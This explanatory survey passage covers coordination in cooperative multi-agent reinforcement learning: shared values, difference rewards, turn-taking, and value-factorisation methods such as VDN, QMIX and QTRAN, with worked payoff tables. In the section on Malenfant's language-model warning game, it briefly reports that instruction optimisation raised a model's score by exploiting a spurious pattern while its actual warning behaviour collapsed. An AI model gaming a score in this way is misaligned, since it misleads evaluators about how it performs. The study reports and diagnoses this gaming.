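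Calculating the distribution requires far more knowledge than an independent learner normally has. The agents must know the environment's probabilities, and during training they need access to each other's neural networks. They also must know each other's policies before they act, although they send no messages while acting.

Mandersloot trained each version 50 times, with a small and a larger network, and counted the runs that ended with the optimal policy:

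| Extra information | Exploration | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each agent tries random actions | 44 | 22 |
| Distribution | Each agent tries random actions | 20 | 22 |
| Distribution | Each agent tries random rules | 26 | 23 |
| None | Both agents explore together | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution | Both agents explore together | 0 | 2 |
| Distribution and the first agent's current rule | Each agent tries random rules | 46 | 46 |

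A rule specifies an action for every history the agent might have at that step. The distribution alone made the small-network learners perform worse, probably because it greatly increased their input without helping them leave a bad equilibrium. The distribution didn't change when an agent tried a random action, because its rule stayed the same, and when it tried a random rule, the distribution changed only at the next step, too late for its partner to respond.

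Exploring together caused a different problem, because an agent that tried opening a door always did so while its partner was acting at random. Even if it chose the treasure door, its expected reward was only (9 + 20 − 100)/3 = −23.67. Many runs therefore ended with both agents always listening, for a total reward of −6. With another million training iterations, two runs of the larger network with the distribution stopped opening doors too early and reached the optimal policy. Extra training did not help the learners without the distribution.

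Showing the second agent the first agent's current rule helped. When the first agent tried a new rule, the second could learn the best reply to it, so the first agent's later attempts earned more. The same approach would work in the two-door game. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 is trying to go to the prize door, it can learn that following its hint is worth 8 and waiting is worth 0. Agent 1 then earns 8 from the attempt instead of 0, and both agents have a reason to stop waiting.

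The 46 successes alone are too close to the plain learners' 44 to show an advantage. A second test gives better evidence. Mandersloot temporarily changed the rewards so that the agents first learned a bad equilibrium, then restored the original rewards. Agents with the distribution and the first agent's rule still reached the optimal policy in 45 of 50 runs with the small network and 43 with the larger one. In the ordinary runs, once plain learners had settled on opening the same door together, they never stopped.

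The distribution is also slow to calculate. For a three-step task, 1,000 training iterations took 106 seconds with it and 20 seconds without it. For a four-step task, they took 4,686 seconds with it and 29 seconds without it. Mandersloot did not test the first agent's rule without the distribution, so the experiments don't show whether the learners needed both.

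## Separate rewards and a shared total: where seeing the others' values is enough

Most of the games so far gave every agent the same reward. Along a river or in a power grid, each agent receives a reward of its own, and the designer judges the team by the sum. Suppose that an upstream agent can take much water or little, and its neighbour downstream has to live on what is left:

| Upstream agent takes | Its own reward | Neighbour's reward | Total |
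|---|---|---|---|
| Much | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Little | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The upstream agent tries both actions, correctly learns that they bring it 5 and 4, and takes much. The team gets half of what it could have, only because the agent doesn't see that those actions bring its neighbour 0 and 6. The earlier difficulties don't arise here. The neighbour makes no choice, so there is no partner behaviour to average over, and nothing shifts while the agent learns. Optimism doesn't help, because 5 is also the highest reward the agent has ever received.

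If it knew those numbers and compared totals, it would take little, even if it gave the neighbour's reward only a fifth of the weight of its own. But an agent built to maximise only its own reward could see the 6 and still take much, because taking little lowers that reward by 1. Revealing the hidden values therefore solves the problem when a designer controls what the agents maximise.

### Adding the neighbours' values

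In the method of Schneider and colleagues, each agent passes its current value estimates to its neighbours, which add them to their own. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, write the update as

Q_i(s_i, a_i) ← (1 − α) · Q_i(s_i, a_i) + α · [R_i + γ Σ f(i, j) · V_j(s′)]

The sum runs over agent i and its neighbours. V_j(s′) is the value of agent j's best action in the next state, and f(i, j) is the weight that agent i gives that value. A common choice is to divide each agent's value equally among that agent and its neighbours.

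R_i is still agent i's own reward, so a neighbour's reward counts only through the value of a later state. Kok and Vlassis point out that the method is the same as independent learning in a game with one state. If both rewards arrived at once, the method would not change the upstream agent's choice.

Suppose instead that the neighbour receives its 0 or 6 one step later. With two agents and equal weights, the upstream agent values taking much at 5 and taking little at 4 + γ · 6/2. When γ is 0.9, the second value is 6.7, so the agent now takes little.

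Schneider and colleagues describe each agent as learning to estimate a weighted sum of everyone's future rewards. With the equal division and fixed policies, the agents' values add up to the value of the whole team, because each value is passed on in full. An agent can still make the wrong choice. If taking little water brought the neighbour 1.5 instead of 6, the total would still be higher than with taking much, but the upstream agent would count only half of the 1.5 and take much.

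Full weights don't solve the problem, because two agents that added each other's whole value at every step would count the same rewards repeatedly. With γ at 0.5 or above, their estimates could grow without limit. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem with a value function that spreads rewards over the graph of which agents influence which, giving less weight to rewards that are later or further away. The paper shows that this function stays well defined over an endless task and that the average of the agents' values equals the team's value.

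Kok and Vlassis tested the original method on eight sensors that track two moving targets. Focusing on a target costs a sensor 1. A hit requires at least three of the four sensors around the target to focus on it at once, and the third hit captures it and pays three sensors 10 each. These are the averages at the end of 10,000 episodes, over ten runs:

| Method | Total reward | Steps per episode |
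|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 6.0 | 31.1 |
| Distributed value functions | 17.0 | 22.4 |
| One value per joint action | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Values for pairs of neighbours | 28.9 | 8.1 |
| Optimal policy, with the same exploration | 38.5 | 3.8 |

Sharing values nearly tripled the reward but left it at less than half of the optimum. A sensor that focuses while its neighbours don't loses 1 and gains nothing, like a predator that attacks alone, and it can't work out what its neighbours are about to do from their values for later states. Agents that kept values for pairs of actions and exchanged messages to choose a joint action made up much of the remaining shortfall.

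In a one-state test with 12 agents, where distributed value functions and independent learning are equivalent, Kok and Vlassis found that the learners ended 13% to 16% below the optimum. A random search that kept the best joint action found so far ended 7% to 9% below it.

*Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) describes a task closer to the river. Each agent looks after one machine in a computer network and earns 1 for every job the machine completes. Rebooting a failing machine loses its current job, but a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. A planner that knew the network's probabilities came very close to the optimum, and distributed value functions did significantly worse. The paper's own method matched the planner without knowing the probabilities, but its agents also exchanged messages to choose their actions together.

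### Averaging estimates over a network

Agents can also try to agree on the value of the whole team. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which each agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The agents try to maximize the long-run average of their mean reward, which ranks joint policies in the same order as the total.

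For a game with one state, their method comes down to two steps. Each agent corrects its estimate for the joint action a with its own reward, and then takes a weighted average of its neighbours' corrected estimates and its own:

Q̃_i(a) = Q_i(a) + β · (r_i − Q_i(a))

Q_i(a) ← Σ c(i, j) · Q̃_j(a)

In the river example, let all estimates start at 0, with β = 0.1 and equal weights. After one round of little water, the upstream agent's estimate is 0.4 and its neighbour's is 0.6, and averaging gives both 0.5. One round of much water gives them 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25. With more rounds, the estimates approach the two agents' mean rewards, 5 for little water and 2.5 for much.

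The weights have to suit the network. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (2025) gives a common formula. Two linked agents give each other's estimates the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own estimate. Suppose three agents in a row have estimates of 9, 0 and 0. One exchange changes these to 6, 3 and 0, the next to 5, 3 and 1, and further exchanges bring all three close to 3. Distant agents eventually count as much as near ones, but their information takes longer to arrive.

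Each agent then adjusts its own policy by comparing the team value of the joint action just played with the average team value over its own alternatives, holding the others' actions fixed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that, with correct team values, these separate adjustments follow the gradient of the team's reward. They also prove that the method converges when the value estimates are linear functions of chosen features. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies a similar approach to continuous actions and to both cooperative and competitive tasks.

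Agents can converge without finding the best joint policy. Suppose the two players in Li and colleagues' trap game each received a private part of the reward. By averaging, they could learn the whole table, but they could still get stuck near 0.9, like the central optimiser that had the table from the start. Revealing the values turns a game with separate rewards into one with a common payoff, where agents can still fall into the traps of common-payoff games.

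The method also gives agents some privacy, since they send estimates and never their rewards or policies. This protection is weak in a team of two. If the upstream agent knows that the mean reward for little water is 5 and that it received 4, it can work out that its neighbour received 6.

### Rewarding each agent for its own effect

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed changing the reward instead of the learning method. Their difference reward is

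D_i(a) = G(a) − G(a_−i)

where G(a) is the team total and G(a_−i) is what the total would be without agent i. Suppose that the neighbour would earn 6 if the upstream agent were not there. The upstream agent then receives 5 − 6 = −1 for taking much and 10 − 6 = 4 for taking little. An ordinary independent learner that receives these rewards takes little, without any messages from its neighbour.

The term G(a_−i) doesn't depend on agent i's action, so when the agent changes its action, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team total. An agent can no longer gain at the team's expense, and the joint optimum is an equilibrium again.

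Giving every agent the team total would create the same incentives, but the signal would be much noisier in a large team. With 100 separate rivers like this one and the upstream agents all choosing at random, the other 99 rivers make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 25, while one agent's choice changes it by 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before that difference was twice its standard error. The other rivers cancel out of the difference reward, so one try of each action is enough.

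G(a_−i) is hard to work out because the team never observes what would have happened without the agent. Estimating it requires either a model of the task or a replay without the agent. A wrong estimate does no harm if the error is the same for all the agent's actions. If the estimate were 4 instead of 6, the upstream agent would receive 1 for much and 6 for little, and the gap would still be 5.

Difference rewards do not remove suboptimal equilibria. If both agents in the climbing game received them, each agent's rewards would change only by an amount that depends on its partner's action. Its best replies would therefore stay the same, and (b, b) would still be an equilibrium.

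### Taking turns at one prize

Agents with separate rewards may also have to share something that only one can use at a time. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied independent Q-learners racing for a jar of honey. At every step, each agent moves closer or stays put, and all positions are visible. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed reward, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The race then starts again.

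Papadopoulos and colleagues measured how well the agents took turns. Their main score looks at every run of n consecutive races, where n is the number of agents. It is 1 if each agent always wins exactly once per run, and it falls when agents tie or the same ones keep winning. These are the scores for learners that could also see who had won the previous race:

| Agents | Q-learners | Random play | Difference |
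|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 | −34% |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 | −60% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 | −74% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | −57% |

The scores rose early in training, while the agents still explored a lot, and then dropped below those of random play. Ordinary fairness measures barely reflected the problem. With five agents, the lowest total reward among agents that earned anything was still 96% of the highest.

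Turn-taking and maximising the team total are different goals, however. With two agents, the total is 100 per race whether they alternate or one wins every time. An agent that always wins has a conflict of interest with the other, because it would lose half of its reward by taking turns. Seeing the other agent's values would not give it a reason to do so, even if it maximised the total, since the total is the same whoever wins.

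If two agents both rush to the jar in every race, they collide and get nothing, although alternating would give each an average of 50 per race. In this coordination failure, neither agent can increase its own reward by changing its behavior alone. If one waits, it still gets 0 while the other collects 100, so its own reward doesn't reflect the benefit to the team. A difference reward would help, since it is −100 for rushing into a collision and 0 for waiting.

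The learners did lose reward in this way. None of the tested set-ups collected more than 67.7% of the available reward, while two agents playing at random collected 81.8%. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several causes, including that yielding brings a reward only several races later and that the agents have no signal for whose turn it is.

Taking turns also depends on memory. The researchers say that even agents that see only positions could represent perfect turn-taking, but this seems wrong for a fixed policy. Every race starts from the same positions, so fixed deterministic policies would produce the same result each time. Agents that know who won the last race can rotate by a simple rule, where each agent takes its turn after a particular other agent has won, but they also failed to learn it. The tests used only one set of learning parameters, so a better-tuned learner might do better.

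### Paying to warn a partner

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had language models play a game in which an agent must give up some reward to help the other. Each of two agents chooses an option for its own case, and one of the options is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by giving up 0.10 in reward for a query and skipping local work worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. An agent receives 0.15 for its own correct choice and another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

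If an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option, these rules give the following payoffs, with agent A's first:

| | B queries | B works locally |
|---|---|---|
| A queries | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| A works locally | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Both agents querying is an equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for each of them. Both working locally is also an equilibrium, and it is risk-dominant because querying is the better choice only if the partner queries more than 90% of the time. If both agents work locally, they have failed to coordinate, even though their interests don't conflict. Telling them each other's payoffs would not solve this problem, since each still has to predict what the other will do.

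The kind of failure depends on the cost of a query:

| Cost of a query | Best for the pair | If the partner queries, an agent does better to | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Both query | Query | Coordination |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Both query | Work locally | Conflict of interest |
| Above 0.30 | Both work locally | Work locally | None |

Malenfant varied this cost while models played the whole game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. So it mostly kept cooperating at costs where an agent could gain by leaving the work to its partner, and nearly stopped when querying no longer benefited the pair.

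Anthropic's Fable 5 queried only 56% of the time when queries were free and 6% at a cost of 0.15, and the team never succeeded at any query cost. When queries are free, querying is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner queries more than 70% of the time. If its partner also queried 56% of the time, Fable 5 would have been right to work locally.

In another test, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that guaranteed the team's success if the agent queried and its failure if the agent worked locally. This removed the coordination problem, and Malenfant then varied the agent's share of the team reward. With two agents, querying benefits the agent only if its share is above 0.35 plus the cost of the query, or 0.45 when that cost is 0.10. Below that share, querying still helps the team but leaves the agent worse off, which is a pure conflict of interest.

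The models understood these payoffs almost perfectly, yet they acted differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its share was just below the limit and always did when it was just above. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, queried in 98% and 46% of the decisions where querying lowered their own reward. They sometimes wrote that they accepted the loss to keep the partner from an unsafe choice. No payoff was hidden, so the difference came from what each model was trying to achieve.

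One possible explanation for Fable 5's results in the two tests is that it is willing to help but does not expect the whole exchange to work. The tests also differed in other ways that could explain the results.

Malenfant also tried to improve the models' behaviour by rewriting their instructions. One method kept the instructions that raised the score. It raised team success for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, but queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

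A second method, CREDIT, uses an idea similar to difference rewards. It replays the same situation with and without the query, in matched cases that differ only in the hidden fact, and credits the query with the difference it makes. Across five models, the resulting agents kept querying even when the pattern changed. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost always completed the whole exchange, while the three smaller open models often failed to use the warnings they received.

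## Training with a shared value: when the team's table is visible to the trainer

Agents that will later act alone often learn in a simulator, where the program that trains them can have access to everything. In centralised training for decentralised execution, the trainer may use every agent's observations, actions and value estimates, and even the true state, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to early work on team decisions and knows of no formal definition of it.

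In a small game, the trainer could learn the joint value table, find the best entry and assign each agent its action. But the table becomes too large as the team grows, and in a Dec-POMDP each agent must choose its action based only on its own history. The most common solution is value factorisation, which trains one team value built from a local value for each agent. After training, each agent plays the action with its highest local value.

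This works only if the agents' separate choices together form the joint action with the highest team value. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition individual-global-max. It ties the agents' choices to the trained team value, which may not match the true table.

### Adding up local values

The simplest team value is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced this method, known as VDN:

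Q_team = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Here h_i is agent i's history. The trainer compares the sum with the team's reward and corrects all the local values by the same error. In a game with one state, each agent's update is

Q_i(a_i) ← Q_i(a_i) + α · (r − Q_team)

VDN is partly meant to deal with spurious rewards, which an agent receives because of something a teammate did out of its sight. Suppose agent 2 delivers an object and earns 5 for the team while agent 1 wanders about. With α = 0.1 and an initial estimate of 0, an independent agent 1 would raise its value for wandering to 0.5. Under VDN, if agent 2's local value already predicts the 5, the error is zero and agent 1's value stays at 0.

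The other problem is the lazy agent, which Sunehag and colleagues observed when a single central learner controlled both players. Once one player has learned something useful, the other's exploration mostly hinders the first and lowers the team's reward, so the second player learns to do nothing. In their example, two footballers share a reward for goals. The weaker player's shots are worse on average, so that player stops shooting.

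Sunehag and colleagues compared the approaches on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, with ten runs each. The agents saw only a few squares around them. Agents trained with VDN did much better overall than both independent and central learners. In one task, Fetch, the team earned 3 for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back. One agent's local value rose just before it delivered an object while its partner's stayed almost flat, although the reward didn't indicate which agent had earned it.

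Even with VDN, one agent still became lazy on the Fetch map with a single corridor unless the two agents shared their network weights. Sharing weights caused problems in another task, where the same fruit was worth ten times as much when one of the players ate it.

### A table that a sum cannot fit

Son and colleagues tested VDN on this game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
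| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents play at random, the sum that fits the nine rewards with the least squared error gives each joint action its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The averages are −5.33 for A, −4 each for B and C, and −4.44 overall. The best joint action, in which both agents choose A, therefore gets −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22. The joint actions with a reward of 0 get −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56, so both agents avoid A and receive 0 instead of 8.

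Son and colleagues' trained networks did the same. After 20,000 steps of random play, agent 1 preferred C and agent 2 preferred B.

Independent learners would find the row and column averages on their own. As long as the agents choose their actions independently, the best sum ranks each agent's actions in the same order as an independent learner would, whatever the mix of actions. In the climbing game, the best sum after random play would lead both agents to choose c. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives the general solution and relates it to difference rewards, which improve an agent's signal but leave suboptimal equilibria in place. VDN's good results in the mazes are consistent with this, since much of the difficulty there was working out which agent had earned the reward.

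The agents could reach the optimum here while acting separately, since local values of 4 for A and 0 for B and C would send both to A. Training favors other values because the sum of these fits the other cells poorly and the training objective counts all nine cells equally. Showing the trainer the joint table therefore helps only if training produces local values that rank the best entry first, and if every agent picks its part of the same entry.

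### Any combination that rises with each local value

*QMIX* (2018) uses a mixing network that can combine the local values in any way, not only by summing them, provided that raising one agent's local value never lowers the team value. The network enforces this by using only non-negative weights, which may depend on the full state. An agent can then maximise its own local value without lowering the team's. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the mixing network could also train agents with limited communication, which would each send their value estimates and receive a correction in return.

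The restriction is that an agent's ranking of its own actions cannot depend on what its partner does. In the table above it does, because A is agent 1's best action if agent 2 plays A and its worst otherwise. No monotone team value fits such a table exactly, so the result depends on which errors the fit accepts:

| Fit | Value of the 8 | Value of the −12s | Value of the 0s | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
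| Best sum | −6.22 | −4.89 | −3.56 | 455 |
| Monotone, 8 valued at −12 | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
| Monotone, A ranked last | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
| Monotone, A ranked first | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) wrongly presents the fit with an error of 400 as the one QMIX would choose if it minimised the error perfectly. The fit in the last row has a smaller error and keeps the optimum. Son and colleagues' trained QMIX nevertheless valued the 8 and the −12s at −8.08, close to the fit that ranks A last. Once the local values rank A last, a gradual change in the ranking has to pass through worse fits, so training by small steps can get stuck. That happens on this table even though the trainer has all the data and a team value that could express the right answer.

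With a penalty above about 13.8, even the best possible fit misses the optimum. If the −12s become −15s, for example, ranking A first gives an error of 450, while ranking it last gives an error of 423. *MAVEN* (2019) proves that QMIX learns a suboptimal policy on a family of tables if the agents visit all joint actions equally often. For two agents with three actions each, its formula allows the missed optimum to have a payoff up to 50% higher than that of the outcome the agents settle on.

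In a game with two optima, the agents must both pick the same one. In the matching game, where the agents earn 10 for choosing the same action, the best-fitting sum of their local values is 5 in every cell, so each agent's local values are tied. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a paper on scheduling communication in teams of language models, notes that agents maximising separately reach the joint optimum only if they break ties consistently.

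QMIX can avoid the tie by valuing one match at 10 and the other three cells at 3.33. Rashid and colleagues describe the two fits of this kind, one for each match. After random play, however, a fit that values both matches and one mismatch at 6.67 and the other mismatch at 0 has the same squared error, and its local values lead the agents to choose the overvalued mismatch. Once the agents mostly play their preferred actions, they repeatedly receive 0 for that mismatch, and this fit's error becomes larger than that of the first two.

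### Fitting the best entry first

QTRAN removes the restriction on the team value. It learns an unrestricted joint value Q alongside the local values and trains the local values to meet two conditions. If each agent observes the full state, these are:

- At the joint action the agents currently prefer, the sum of the local values equals Q.
- At every other joint action, the sum is at least as high as Q.

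A suboptimal choice cannot satisfy both conditions. Suppose the agents prefer (B, B), where the reward is 0. The first condition makes the sum there 0, but the second makes the sum at (A, A) at least 8, so (B, B) cannot have the highest sum. In Son and colleagues' test, the local values for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which sum to 8.00, and the agents chose the optimum, (A, A).

The conditions don't require the sum to match the low payoffs. At one of the joint actions that pay −12, the sum was 6.13, which did no harm because it was still below 8.

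Son and colleagues also used a joint hunt that penalized a lone catch by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. With the lowest penalty, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt. With higher penalties and four predators, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN agents still cooperated in most settings, but the basic version of QTRAN failed to reach a positive reward with four predators and the highest penalty. A variant with a stricter second condition was still improving after ten million steps.

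Neural networks meet such conditions only approximately, which may explain why QTRAN's success on the small table does not always carry over. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later methods often outperform QTRAN.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotone team value but changes how much each error counts. In its idealised form, an error at the best joint action has weight 1 and any other error has a smaller weight α. With penalties of −15, the fit that ranks A first is the better one for any α below about 0.93. Because the trainer usually can't search for the best joint action, a second version gives full weight to every joint action whose value is currently underestimated, in case it is the best one. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for both versions, some α above zero gives the correct joint action the highest fitted team value.

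That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because several joint actions can share the maximum fitted team value. Suppose each agent has four actions, and the team's reward is 4 for (A, A), 0 for the six other joint actions that include A, and 3.9 for the remaining nine. Under the idealised weighting, a fit in which both agents rank A first has an error of at least 54.8α. Another monotone fit assigns 4 to every joint action in which agent 1 plays A and fits the rest exactly. Its error is only 48α, but agent 2 now ranks A last. When α is small, the best fit is of this second kind, so the agents choose a joint action with a reward of 0, even though no joint action has a higher fitted value than (A, A). No larger α makes the best fit one in which both agents rank A first, because 48α is always below 54.8α.

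*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a table with the same kind of failure. Even if the agents already prefer the optimum, training with Weighted QMIX leads them away from it for any value of α.

In practice, Weighted QMIX improved on QMIX in hard coordination tasks. Rashid and colleagues tested eight predators with a penalty of −2 when one attempted a capture alone. QMIX never learned a policy with a positive reward, while both practical versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. QPLEX, which can represent any joint table, also failed. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because QPLEX's training can settle on any of several suboptimal joint actions, so the result depends on which joint action the agents prefer early on.

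Weighted QMIX also performed better under heavy exploration on several StarCraft maps. On the corridor map, however, it did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the network that estimates the unrestricted joint value.

Tao and colleagues' own remedy trains in rounds. After each round, it subtracts the value of the joint action just chosen from the whole table and sets every negative result to zero. If the first round ends at a joint action that pays 0, Son and colleagues' table becomes:

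| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now A has the highest average for both agents, so even a plain sum leads them to the optimum. Independent learners could clip their own rewards in the same way if payoffs were fixed, but with random payoffs they would keep the lucky rewards and discard the unlucky ones. A trainer can avoid this by averaging each joint action's rewards before clipping. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the method did better than earlier ones on the joint hunt and StarCraft.

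*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) drops QMIX's restriction. An unrestricted mixing network can fit the whole table perfectly, but the local values may then be arbitrary, so the agents' highest-valued actions may not form the best joint action. Uniformly random play does not correct this, but when the agents mostly played their highest-valued actions, the unrestricted network consistently found the optimum of a difficult payoff table.

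Hu and colleagues also claim to prove that training moves away from perfect fits whose local values point to the wrong joint action. This cannot be right as stated. Training minimises an average of squared errors, which is zero at any perfect fit, so no change to the local values can reduce it. The experiments suggest that near-greedy play helps, but the reason must lie in how the agents reach a good fit.

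### An unrestricted team value and separate agents

The methods so far build the team value from local values or tie the two together. Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, separate them. Their method, Dec-ADQN, trains an unrestricted team value U that takes in the full state and everyone's histories and actions. It then trains each agent's local value, on its own, to predict the same targets:

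target = reward + γ · U(next state, next histories, preferred joint action)

An agent cannot see everything that U depends on, so its best prediction is an average. With U and the policies held fixed, Bhati and colleagues prove that

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[U | h_i, a_i]

This is the team value the agent should expect, given what it has seen and what it is about to do, averaged over what its partners may have seen and may do. It is the same as an independent learner's local value. A game with one state has no next state, so the target is just the reward and Dec-ADQN is the same as independent Q-learning. After random play on Son and colleagues' table, Dec-ADQN too would give A a value of −5.33 and the other actions −4.

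The method can help when there are later steps. At the meeting point in Boutilier's game, U has separate values for matching and mismatching. If the agents' preferred actions match, the target at the fork uses the value of a match, and a partner's exploratory mistake doesn't lower it. An independent learner's estimate at the meeting point mixes the values of matching and mismatching, so one mismatch could send the learner back to the safe route.

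Bhati and colleagues' guarantee covers an idealised version of their method, in which the trainer computes U and then the local values exactly for the current joint policy, and lets one randomly chosen agent improve its policy. As with JESP, the process ends at a person-by-person optimal policy, which may not be the joint optimum. If it starts from (B, B) in Son and colleagues' table, it stops at once, because an agent that switches alone to A lowers the reward from 0 to −12.

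The practical version trains everything at once and has no such guarantee. Bhati and colleagues tested it in simulated kitchens, where two cooks with a limited view prepare and deliver soup. Over five runs per layout, it matched or beat independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX in all five kitchens. Its advantage was clearest where the cooks depended on each other, for example because only one could reach the ingredients.

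In one kitchen, the cooks could pass ingredients over a counter or carry them the long way round. Only Dec-ADQN and VDN scored at all there. VDN always learned to carry the ingredients, while Dec-ADQN learned to pass them in some runs and carry them in others, as one would expect of a method that can stop at more than one equilibrium.

On StarCraft-style battles with random units and starting positions, Dec-ADQN did worse than value factorisation. Bhati and colleagues suggest this is because each local value has to average over too many different situations. Fixing the units or positions improved Dec-ADQN's results, but Bhati and colleagues note that this might have helped other methods too.

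### Critics that exchange their values

The trainer can be split among the agents instead of being a single central program. *Distributed Critics using Counterfactual Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues) presents a method called CVDC, in which each agent has its own critic. During training, the critics send one another observations, actions and value estimates, but each agent's policy still uses only that agent's own observations.

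Vanneste and colleagues point out that any team value can be written as a sum of per-agent values if each per-agent value may depend on every agent's observations and actions. At worst, each of the n critics learns 1/n of the team value. VDN's sum fails on Son and colleagues' table because each term depends on only one agent's action. CVDC's critics do not have that limit.

Each critic then measures how much its own agent's action contributed by subtracting the average team value over that agent's possible actions from the team value, as in the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues. For example, if agent 2 plays A, the average over agent 1's three actions is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, so agent 1's credit for playing A is 13.33. If agent 2 plays B or C, the average is −4 and the credit for playing A is −8.

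These credits are exact, but a policy-gradient learner averages them over its partner's actions. Against a random partner, A's average credit is (13.33 − 8 − 8)/3 = −0.89, so the agent becomes less likely to play A. Exchanging values gives each agent a clearer signal about its own effect but does not lead the pair to the best joint outcome.

Vanneste and colleagues' experiments tested credit assignment and missing information more than traps of this kind. Agents moved to landmarks, spread out to cover several of them, or followed messages from a speaker who alone knew the target. CVDC did better than policy learners of the same kind whose central critic was built like VDN, like QMIX or as one ordinary network. In the speaker task, agents could score about −35 by staying midway between the landmarks and about −20 by learning to communicate. Critics built like VDN or QMIX had trouble there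 because each agent's part of the value was computed without the other agents' observations.

CVDC worked almost as well when the agents shared no network weights, except in the speaker task. There, each listener could react differently to the same message, which made it harder for the speaker to find a code that suited them all.
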